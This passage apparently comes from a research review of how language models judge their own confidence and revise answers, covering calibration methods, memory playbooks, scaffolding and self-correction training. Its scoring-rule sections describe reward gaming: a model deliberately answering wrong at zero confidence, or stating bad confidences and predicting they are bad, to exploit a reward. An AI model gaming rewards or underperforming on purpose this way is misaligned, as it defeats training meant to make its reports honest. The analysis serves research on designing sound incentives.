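Sinha and colleagues did not tell the models that their earlier totals were wrong, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gains in larger models. A capable model may avoid a mistake that is clearly labelled in the record but still build on an unlabelled one. If so, labelling errors would be safer than leaving them unlabelled or deleting them.

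### Tallies and summaries

Researchers have used bandit problems to study how to organise a history of many attempts. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, and has to balance exploiting the option that looks best against exploring others that may be better.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In the harder version, the model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others 40%. The researchers varied the model, the wording, whether the model reasoned step by step, and whether it saw a list of every round or a summary of each button's number of tries and average reward.

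The only combination that led to reliable exploration was GPT-4 with a summary, step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that hinted at the need to explore. In most of the others, the model often settled on one button early and never tried the best one again. Step-by-step reasoning was not enough without the summary, which shows that the summary helped. The experiment does not show that the summary would have been enough alone, because the successful combination also included the hint.

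The summary loses nothing that matters here, because the order of the rounds is irrelevant. A standard algorithm, UCB, needs only the average payoff x̄ of each button, the number of times n the player has tried it and the number of rounds t so far. It chooses the button with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely tried. After 20 rounds, a button tried 12 times would get a bonus of 0.71, and a button with the same average payoff tried only twice would get 1.73. Nie and colleagues, in *EVOLvE* (2024), went further than the summary and gave models both terms for each option. An ordinary program then does most of the calculation, and the model only has to combine the two terms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also note that in more complex problems nobody may know what a good summary should contain.

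A summary can also describe how well a model judges itself. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, had models answer 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and state their confidence in each answer. With c as the confidence and four options per question, the score was

Right answer: 30 × log₂(4c)

Wrong answer: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. Each model then received a record of the game before each new question. The record listed every answer with its confidence and result, gave running averages of confidence and accuracy, and labelled the model "overconfident" when its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than five points. The new questions covered trivia, school mathematics and academic subjects. The table averages the results for four models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

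| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues report that the full method cut calibration error by 58%, but most of that came from step-by-step reasoning, largely because it made more answers right. For example, Llama 3.1 8B solved 12.8% of the mathematics problems when given only the question and 82.2% with the full method, so its high confidence became much more accurate. The record reduced calibration error by only 0.03 to 0.04. It also slightly lowered AUROC when the models were already reasoning, so it adjusted their general level of confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

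The scores probably had little to do with the improvement. Fang and colleagues also tried a linear rule, which gave c − 0.25 for a right answer and took away the same amount for a wrong one. They describe this rule as rewarding honesty, but it does not. If q is the true chance of being right, the expected score is

q(c − 0.25) − (1 − q)(c − 0.25) = (2q − 1)(c − 0.25)

Under the linear rule, the best strategy whenever q is above 50% is to state the highest confidence allowed. Yet the rule raised the average calibration error by only 0.011. The models were apparently responding to the record of their results or to the label, not to the incentive.

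A record of ten questions worked about as well as one of 50, and on the academic questions Llama 3.1 8B was less well calibrated with a record of 100 than with one of 50. Every result in the record was correct, which was not true of the user reactions in LADDER.

### Written lessons, memories and playbooks

A tally records how often a model failed, but not what to do differently. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds that information in a loop:

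1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator, such as a test suite, a fixed rule or another model, judges the attempt.
3. The model reads the attempt and the verdict, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The harness stores this account, usually keeping only the last one to three.
5. The model attempts the same task again with the stored accounts in its context.

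The loop repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of attempts. Because each round also gives the model another try, an improvement doesn't show that the written lesson helped. Shinn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. The model solved 60% with a single attempt, 60% when it could run tests and retry without writing reflections, 52% with reflections but no tests, and 68% with both. Reflection helped only when the model had test results to reflect on, and without them the model did worse than with a single attempt. However, the gain from 60% to 68% is only four more problems solved.

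On questions that required combining facts from several documents, adding a written reflection improved results by 8 percentage points over showing the model its last attempt. Both versions allowed retries, which makes this a fairer test of structure. Weatherhead and colleagues found much less benefit from written explanations when models had to invent test questions. How much a lesson helps probably depends on whether the model can use it directly in its next attempt.

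Reflexion's lessons apply to one task, but newer methods collect lessons that a model can use on other tasks, as the robot-programming agent did with its library of notes. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) has a model judge its own finished attempts and turn each into a few short entries with a title, a description and advice. Before a new task, the harness retrieves the most relevant entries.

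In one of the study's comparisons, adding failed attempts to a model's memory helped when the memory held lessons but hurt when it held procedures to follow. On shopping tasks in a simulated web browser, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. With an older method, which stored reusable sequences of actions, success fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failures. Retrieving more past experiences did not help either. Success was highest when the harness retrieved one and fell to 44.4% when it retrieved four.

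*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a "playbook", a long list of separate pieces of advice, each with counts of how often it has helped or done harm. One copy of the model attempts tasks, a second draws lessons from the results and a third proposes additions. An ordinary program then merges the additions into the list, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook.

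The researchers chose this design because rewriting can destroy information. In one run, a model that rewrote its notes after every task had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and had an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next step it cut the notes to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

The playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without the separate copy for drawing lessons and repeated passes through the training tasks, the score was 55.1%, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on these two additions. But building even the simpler playbook takes extra computation, so this still isn't a comparison with the original agent at equal computation. The method also needs reliable feedback. When the researchers removed the correct answers from a set of financial tasks,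 the playbook could make performance worse, presumably because it filled up with false lessons.

### Do stronger models still need scaffolding?

In two earlier studies of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, a better model or more reasoning often improved results more than changing the agent's design did. After these studies, Rodionov held a version of the view that scaffolding should matter less as models improve, because a stronger model might work out for itself how to keep notes, check its work and recover from errors. But all the agents in the studies had some scaffolding made for the games, so the studies couldn't show what would happen without it.

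In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran the missing test in October 2026 with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had the same instructions and tools for both ARC-AGI-3 (a set of mazes) and Terminal-Bench (practical command-line jobs). It could keep notes and write its own programs.

Changing one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty was enough to improve its results. When it stopped, a short script reminded it of the goal, suggested rereading the task description if necessary, and told it to continue, but gave no advice about the difficulty itself. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points across the four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Scores on the mazes rose in seven of eight comparisons, and those on Terminal-Bench changed little.

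An agent with scaffolding designed for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffolding organised the agent's records by level and attempt and controlled when a game restarted, but contained no extra rules or solutions. Rodionov added only one of these features to the general agent, a script that restarted the game after each loss. This closed about 34–60% of the gap between the two agents, even though the task description already told the general agent how to handle restarts.

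Stronger models therefore still benefited from procedures that they could in principle have followed unaided. However, the agents that scored higher in the games also used more tokens, and Rodionov did not compare them at equal token counts. The instruction to stop and report may have worked mainly because it kept the agent thinking longer. Letting the original agent work until it had used the same number of tokens would test this.

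Other comparisons suggest that the model usually matters more than its scaffolding. Rodionov cites a study by Bandel and colleagues, which tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. The choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the design did, but results with the same model still varied by design.

Some scaffolding seems to become less useful as models improve, because it makes up for a weakness that later models lack. Models above 3 billion parameters mostly don't copy their failed commands, reasoning models largely ignored their earlier addition errors, and GPT-5.5 could add up complete feedback almost perfectly without a program to do it. Scaffolding that gives a model information it can't get by thinking harder, such as whether a server error is temporary, seems more likely to remain useful.

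More experience does not replace either kind. Before some of the mazes, Rodionov gave the agents seven tutorial mazes. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores on the final maze at both levels of reasoning effort. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower of its two levels and had small, mixed effects at the higher one.

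## How can a model's judgement of itself be made more accurate?

Developers can change how they ask the model for its confidence, correct the stated figure, or train the model. Changing the question needs no data, and correcting the figure needs only about a hundred tasks with known outcomes. Training usually needs thousands of tasks and access to the weights.

### Prompting and repeated sampling

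Prompts can change a model's overall confidence, but they do less to help it identify its wrong answers. Asking reviewers to look for bugs and showing a model its past results both improved calibration more clearly than discrimination.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tested MetaFaith, an earlier method that prompts a model to reflect on its own certainty. The study compared the confidence a model expressed with how consistently it gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that always expressed the same confidence would score about 0.5. Across ten datasets, the prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.60 to 0.67 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.63. Accuracy fell by three to four percentage points in both models.

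Repeated sampling estimates a model's output consistency, but for multiple-choice questions a developer with access to token probabilities can calculate it directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, define it as

Consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. A model that gives every option the same probability has a consistency of 0, and one that always picks the same option has a consistency of 1.

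A model that gives 70% probability to one of four options and 10% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.32. If it gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others, its consistency rises to 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right.

### Fitted corrections

A developer who knows how often a model is right when it states 95% can replace that figure with a better one. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b, fitted to past tasks with known outcomes. For a stated confidence c,

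corrected confidence = σ(a × log(c / (1 − c)) + b)

The logarithm turns the probability into log-odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a stated 95% becomes 62% and a stated 80% becomes 42%.

This correction can't change AUROC as long as a is positive. If the model's stated confidence is higher for one task than for another, the corrected confidence is too, so every pair of a success and a failure keeps its order. AUROC depends only on that order. The same is true of any strictly increasing correction.

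*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested this on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Shen fitted each correction to 200 questions and tested it on other questions. Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and question set. The table shows five of them.

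| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, as stated | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

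After correction, Gemma3-1B's confidence was well calibrated but almost useless for finding its mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.516, where 0.5 is chance, so the correction had mostly lowered the model's high confidence to near its average accuracy.

Temperature scaling is simpler and only divides the log-odds by a number T. A large T brings every confidence closer to 50%, but it can't move one from above 50% to below it. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, its ECE after scaling must stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, that limit is 0.276, and the best T gave an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling avoids this problem because b can shift every confidence downwards. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* also found temperature scaling generally ineffective.

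A third method, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps that never go down. It calibrated the models about as well as Platt scaling did, but it often corrected several stated confidence levels to the same value. In Shen's experiment, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, which leaves a user fewer cut-offs for deciding which answers to check.

Corrections also need refitting for new kinds of task. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC, which leaves its confidence almost unchanged, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which lowers a confidence of 95% to 58%. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) likewise found that corrections fitted to mathematics questions transferred unevenly between datasets and between models.

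A developer who fits a separate correction for each subject can improve the confidence ranking across all subjects combined, because the corrections lower confidence in the subjects where the model does badly. The information about which subjects those are comes from the corrections, and the ranking within each subject stays the same.

*Pinocchio* (2026) found the same limit when it applied Platt scaling to a separately trained estimator that judges models' responses. Fitting the scaling on about 100 labelled examples for each model reduced the estimator's ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. But the estimator was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in a domain missing from its training data, and the scaling did not fix this.

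Weak discrimination limits how much work a user can safely leave to a model. Shen looked for confidence cut-offs above which a model's error rate would be below 20%, allowing for the small number of questions used to choose the cut-off. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a cut-off, and none had one that would keep the error rate below 10%.

For two of those three combinations, the result was mostly due to the model's high accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the ARC questions on its own with an error rate of 8.1%, barely lower than its 8.2% on the whole test. Its confidence was more useful on TruthfulQA, where the cut-off kept 43.6% of the answers and reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

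### Rewarding an honest probability

Training can do what a fitted correction cannot, which is to change the order in which a model ranks its answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, answer and then state its confidence q. They subtracted the squared error used in the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

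Reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

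Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and about 0.24 if it states 95%. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, its reward is 0.

Without the reward for accuracy, a model could get a perfect score on the squared error by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, which is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, also favours honest probabilities. But if it replaced the squared error here, the model would do better to be wrong on purpose on some questions, even with the reward for accuracy. An honest model with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero. Raising the bonus for right answers would reduce this problem but not remove it for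 very hard questions.

The combined reward gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. Under it, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring adds 0.10 in both cases.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. They compared the result with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and with a separate model trained to judge that model's answers. The last three columns show averages over six other tests, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

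| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
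| Training with the combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward made the model's confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of right answers. But its advantage over methods that need less compute was smaller than it looks from the ECE. The ordinary model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better, and a fitted correction could probably have fixed their poor calibration. The model trained with the combined reward had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62%.

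The results on the other tests are stronger evidence for training. On those tests, the token probabilities and the second model became much worse at ranking answers, but the trained model's AUROC barely changed. Its calibration transferred less well, with ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.21. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model had shown a similar pattern on arithmetic.

Damani and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why their method transfers better than a second model. The trained model can reason about its uncertainty before stating a number, it can use the same internal information that produced the answer, and it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training.

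They also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems, which gave an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 after ordinary training. Calibration improved further when the model first imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. But this version lost a good deal of accuracy on other subjects, perhaps because the imitation stage overwrote some of what it had learned earlier.

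After training, the model's confidence also varied less when it reached the same answer by different lines of reasoning, and the model less often gave high confidence to two incompatible answers. Developers can use this confidence to weight votes among several sampled answers, which improved both accuracy and calibration.

### Training with metacognitive feedback

Faithful calibration means matching a model's stated confidence to how consistently it gives the same answer, while factual calibration means matching it to how often the answers are correct. A model can achieve the first without the second. If it gives the same wrong date in each of ten samples and states 100% confidence, its confidence matches its consistency, but its accuracy is zero.

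Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback (RLMF), which Liu, Caciularu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, mainly trains faithful calibration. The model writes several responses to each question and attaches a confidence to every sentence. The researchers compare each confidence with how consistently the model's other responses support the sentence. F is the share of sentences where the two are within 0.1 of each other. They then ask the model to estimate F, and call its estimate F̂. The self-judgement score is

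Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

Z measures how well the model judged its own confidence statements. A model that made poor statements and judged them to be poor would have a high Z.

The underlying training method gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of all responses to the same question. It makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. RLMF splits the advantage into a part for faithfulness and a part for everything else, including accuracy, factual calibration and correct formatting. If the faithfulness part is positive, RLMF multiplies it by 1 + Z.

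For example, three of the four confidences might match in each of two responses, so F = 0.75, and the faithfulness part of the advantage might be 2 for both. If the model estimates F̂ = 0.75 for the first response, Z is 1 and the faithfulness part becomes 4. If it estimates F̂ = 0.25 for the second, Z is 0.75 and the faithfulness part becomes 3.5. Training then reinforces the first response more strongly.

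The researchers also let each model help choose its training data from PopQA, a set of factual questions. Each model rated how well the wording of its answers matched its internal confidence, and the researchers trained it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. The table shows average faithfulness over ten datasets, with and without each addition.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
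|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary rewards, with self-selected data | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, without self-selected data | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RLMF, with self-selected data | 0.84 | 0.83 |

RLMF's largest reported gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, 63%, comes from Qwen3-8B, on which the ordinary method failed. For Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller Qwen models, scores rose from 0.75–0.77 to 0.82–0.84. The trained models also scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though the larger models had the MetaFaith prompts. The larger models answered far more questions correctly, so the small models' advantage came from expressing uncertainty better, not from greater knowledge.

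Liu and colleagues also tested variations of the method on Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying the whole advantage by 1 + Z, rather than just its faithfulness part, lowered the faithfulness score from 0.84 to 0.71 and accuracy from 41% to 17%. Applying the multiplier to below-average responses as well did similar harm.

Another variation used Z as a separate reward. This gave faithfulness scores of up to 0.83, but accuracy of at most 31%. The model can also exploit a separate reward by stating bad confidences and correctly predicting that they are bad. RLMF largely avoids this by applying Z only to responses with above-average faithfulness.

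These variations do not fully establish that self-judgement caused the improvement. A model that always guessed F̂ = 0.5 would always have a Z of at least 0.75, so RLMF would multiply the faithfulness part by between 1.75 and 2 even if the model could not judge itself at all. Some of the benefit may come from this near-doubling. A run that multiplied the faithfulness part by the same fixed number for every above-average response would test this.

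The results also depended on small details in ways that are hard to explain. Changing the exponent in Z from 2 to 1, 3/4 or 1/2 gave faithfulness scores of 0.77, 0.62 and 0.74, respectively. A real effect of the exponent would probably produce a smoother pattern, so the scores may vary a good deal between training runs.

Faithful and factual calibration did not always improve together. Compared with no training, RLMF improved the Brier score of each model's consistency against its accuracy in all four models. But in Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF gave a score of 0.26, worse than the 0.20 from ordinary rewards, although it made the model's statements more faithful. Users need faithful calibration to know what a model would say if asked again, and factual calibration to know whether its answer is right.

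### Training agents on the outcome

An agent's confidence should predict whether the whole attempt will succeed, since a sensible step can still be part of a failed attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this in three text-based simulations. The agent stated a confidence c at every step. When the attempt ended, each confidence received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

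The first experiment used recordings of attempts by the untrained agent. Training raised AUROC from near chance to 0.68 in household tasks (ALFWorld), 0.72 in text adventures (TextWorld) and 0.85 in online shopping (WebShop). Six formulas for the confidence reward gave similar results on the shopping tasks. Without a confidence reward, AUROC was 0.56.

Much of the agent's apparent foresight came from how far it was into the task. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so a late step is more likely to come from a failed attempt. A simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, higher than the trained agent's in two of the three simulations. After controlling for these two features, the trained agent's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training.

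Before training, the entropy of the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three simulations. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor, partly because entropy had become less informative, with entropy's AUROC falling to 0.43 on the shopping tasks.

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at the household tasks. It succeeded in about 20% of them both before and after training. The table gives the range across four versions of the confidence reward.

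| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The large fall in ECE mostly shows that the agent had learned how often it fails. Successful attempts were short, so they contained only 5.7% of all steps. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about the same as the worst of the trained versions.

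Training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and it recognised them earlier. Before training, it stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. Afterwards, its first stated confidence gave some indication of whether it would succeed, although it had not yet seen the result of any action. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%.

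However, the agent did not clearly improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The training method helps to explain this. The agent made six attempts at each task, and when all six failed, the reward pushed its confidence down at every step. A group of six failures teaches the agent that the task is hard, but it can learn what a promising attempt looks like only from groups that include both successes and failures.

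In the text adventures, the agent did get somewhat better at judging individual attempts early on. AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over the whole attempt. This training could therefore help users decide which tasks to hand over, but it helps less with deciding when to abandon an attempt.

### Training a model to recognise what it knows

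Park and colleagues trained models to say whether they know an answer. They made noisy copies of each model and combined the best ones. Under their scoring, a model with probability p of answering correctly earns an average of 2p points by claiming to know and 1 point by saying it doesn't, so it should claim to know whenever p is above 50%. It also gains nothing by failing on purpose.

The table shows the results on trivia, where d′ measures how well the claims separate right answers from wrong ones.

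| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

After training, these small models separated what they knew from what they didn't about as well as GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the same study. The Qwen models' AUROC also rose to about 0.75, although they were trained only on yes-or-no claims.

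The skill carried over to a kind of prompt that had not been part of the training. Park and colleagues asked the trivia questions again and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of replies that were either a right answer or a justified "I don't know" rose from 60% to 78%.

The researchers also tested whether the models were merely reacting to familiar names. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained it to judge its own knowledge using ordinary trivia. On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model had never practised judging its knowledge of those events, so it was probably using some internal sign of whether it could recall the answer.

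Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes to Qwen2.5 1.5B raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.75, about three-quarters of the gain from applying all of them.

### What does the training teach?

A model can predict its accuracy well by tracking how consistent its answers are, because a competent model is usually consistent when it is right. In September 2026, Yax and colleagues tested whether trained models had learned anything beyond tracking this consistency.

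Researchers trained ten small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.2 3B, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on each question was the probability that the model, before this training, gave to the right option. To predict it before the model answered, the researchers trained a small set of added weights and a probe on the model's final activations. They reserved whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

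Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Every model improved on every dataset. However, training may not account for all of the gain, because the first figure comes from stated percentages and the second from a probe.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or output consistency more closely. For Qwen3.5-9B on the held-out medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The probe predicted high accuracy for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted less than 25%, the score expected from guessing, although the model scored much lower than that on many questions.

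The result was the opposite in arithmetic, where the held-out topic was multiplication by a single digit and the training data included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. The same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so they exposed many of its confident errors.

The researchers suspected that the difference depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions, so they tested every trained model on all the datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and the academic subjects. Across individual questions, predictions followed consistency more closely the further the question was from the training data (a correlation of 0.49).

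Predictions began to follow consistency early in training. Later, they came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on distant topics. Yax and colleagues compare the first ability to looking inward at how settled an answer is, and the second to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model succeed and fail on similar questions.

To test whether the probe was simply reading consistency from the final activations, which directly determine the answer probabilities, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the model. The predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but they still followed consistency on the academic and medical questions, so the probe did not need the final activations to track it. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

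On unfamiliar topics, a model trained this way gives a quick estimate of what repeated sampling could measure directly. The estimate takes less computation, but it misses the same confident errors that sampling misses. The model can learn to detect those errors only if its training data include outcomes from similar questions, because only the outcomes show that a settled belief is false.

The same explanation could apply to Park and colleagues' test with invented events. A model would probably answer more consistently about facts it had learned than about facts it had not, so consistency alone could have produced the improvement. Consistency might also explain why discrimination carried over to new subjects in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Neither result shows that a model can recognise a mistake it makes consistently on an unfamiliar topic.

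Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect some such mistakes from its own internal signals. A model trained on text that contains errors can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and both may produce the same signal. People may face a similar limit. In a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which Yax and colleagues cite, people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

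The limit may be less strict for larger models and for tasks that allow reasoning. A model that works through a calculation can find a contradiction it would miss by answering immediately, and an agent can run a test. Yax and colleagues asked for immediate answers to factual questions, so their models could do neither. Repeating their comparison on models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward would show whether reasoning about uncertainty helps a model detect its confident errors or only helps it estimate its consistency better.

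## Can models be trained to make better use of feedback?

Training can make models better at revising their answers, and some of the improvement carries over to tasks outside the training data. But most of these training methods correct a model only when it is wrong, so it gets no practice in rejecting false corrections.

### Why single answers teach little about revision

In ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics or code, a model answers a question, gets a score and moves on to another question. It never receives a correction, so training doesn't reward it for responding well to one.

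This training can even make models worse at revising their answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model in this way on mathematics problems and then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. The share of distinct answers from published models also fell after reinforcement learning, from 78.0% to 65.7% in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion.

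The cause is probably that training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If a model ignores the correction and gives each answer y a probability q(y), two attempts will match with probability

P(same answer) = Σ q(y)²

A model that gives one answer a 50% probability and five others 10% each will repeat its first answer on a second try 30% of the time. If training raises the most likely answer to 90% and leaves 10% for one other, the model will repeat its first answer 82% of the time.

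### SCoRe and the second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early attempt to train revision directly. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was right. Rewards during training are based on an answer key, but the model has no outside help afterwards, so SCoRe trains self-correction rather than the use of a specific correction.

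The researchers first tried fine-tuning on examples of corrections. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
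| Fine-tuning on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning failed partly because the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the trained model made different ones. A model fine-tuned on paired answers did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing another model's faulty programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but its accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points when it revised its own programs.

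Fine-tuned models also learned to change very little. When the training data also included pairs in which both answers were right, the model trained on paired answers corrected no mistakes and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

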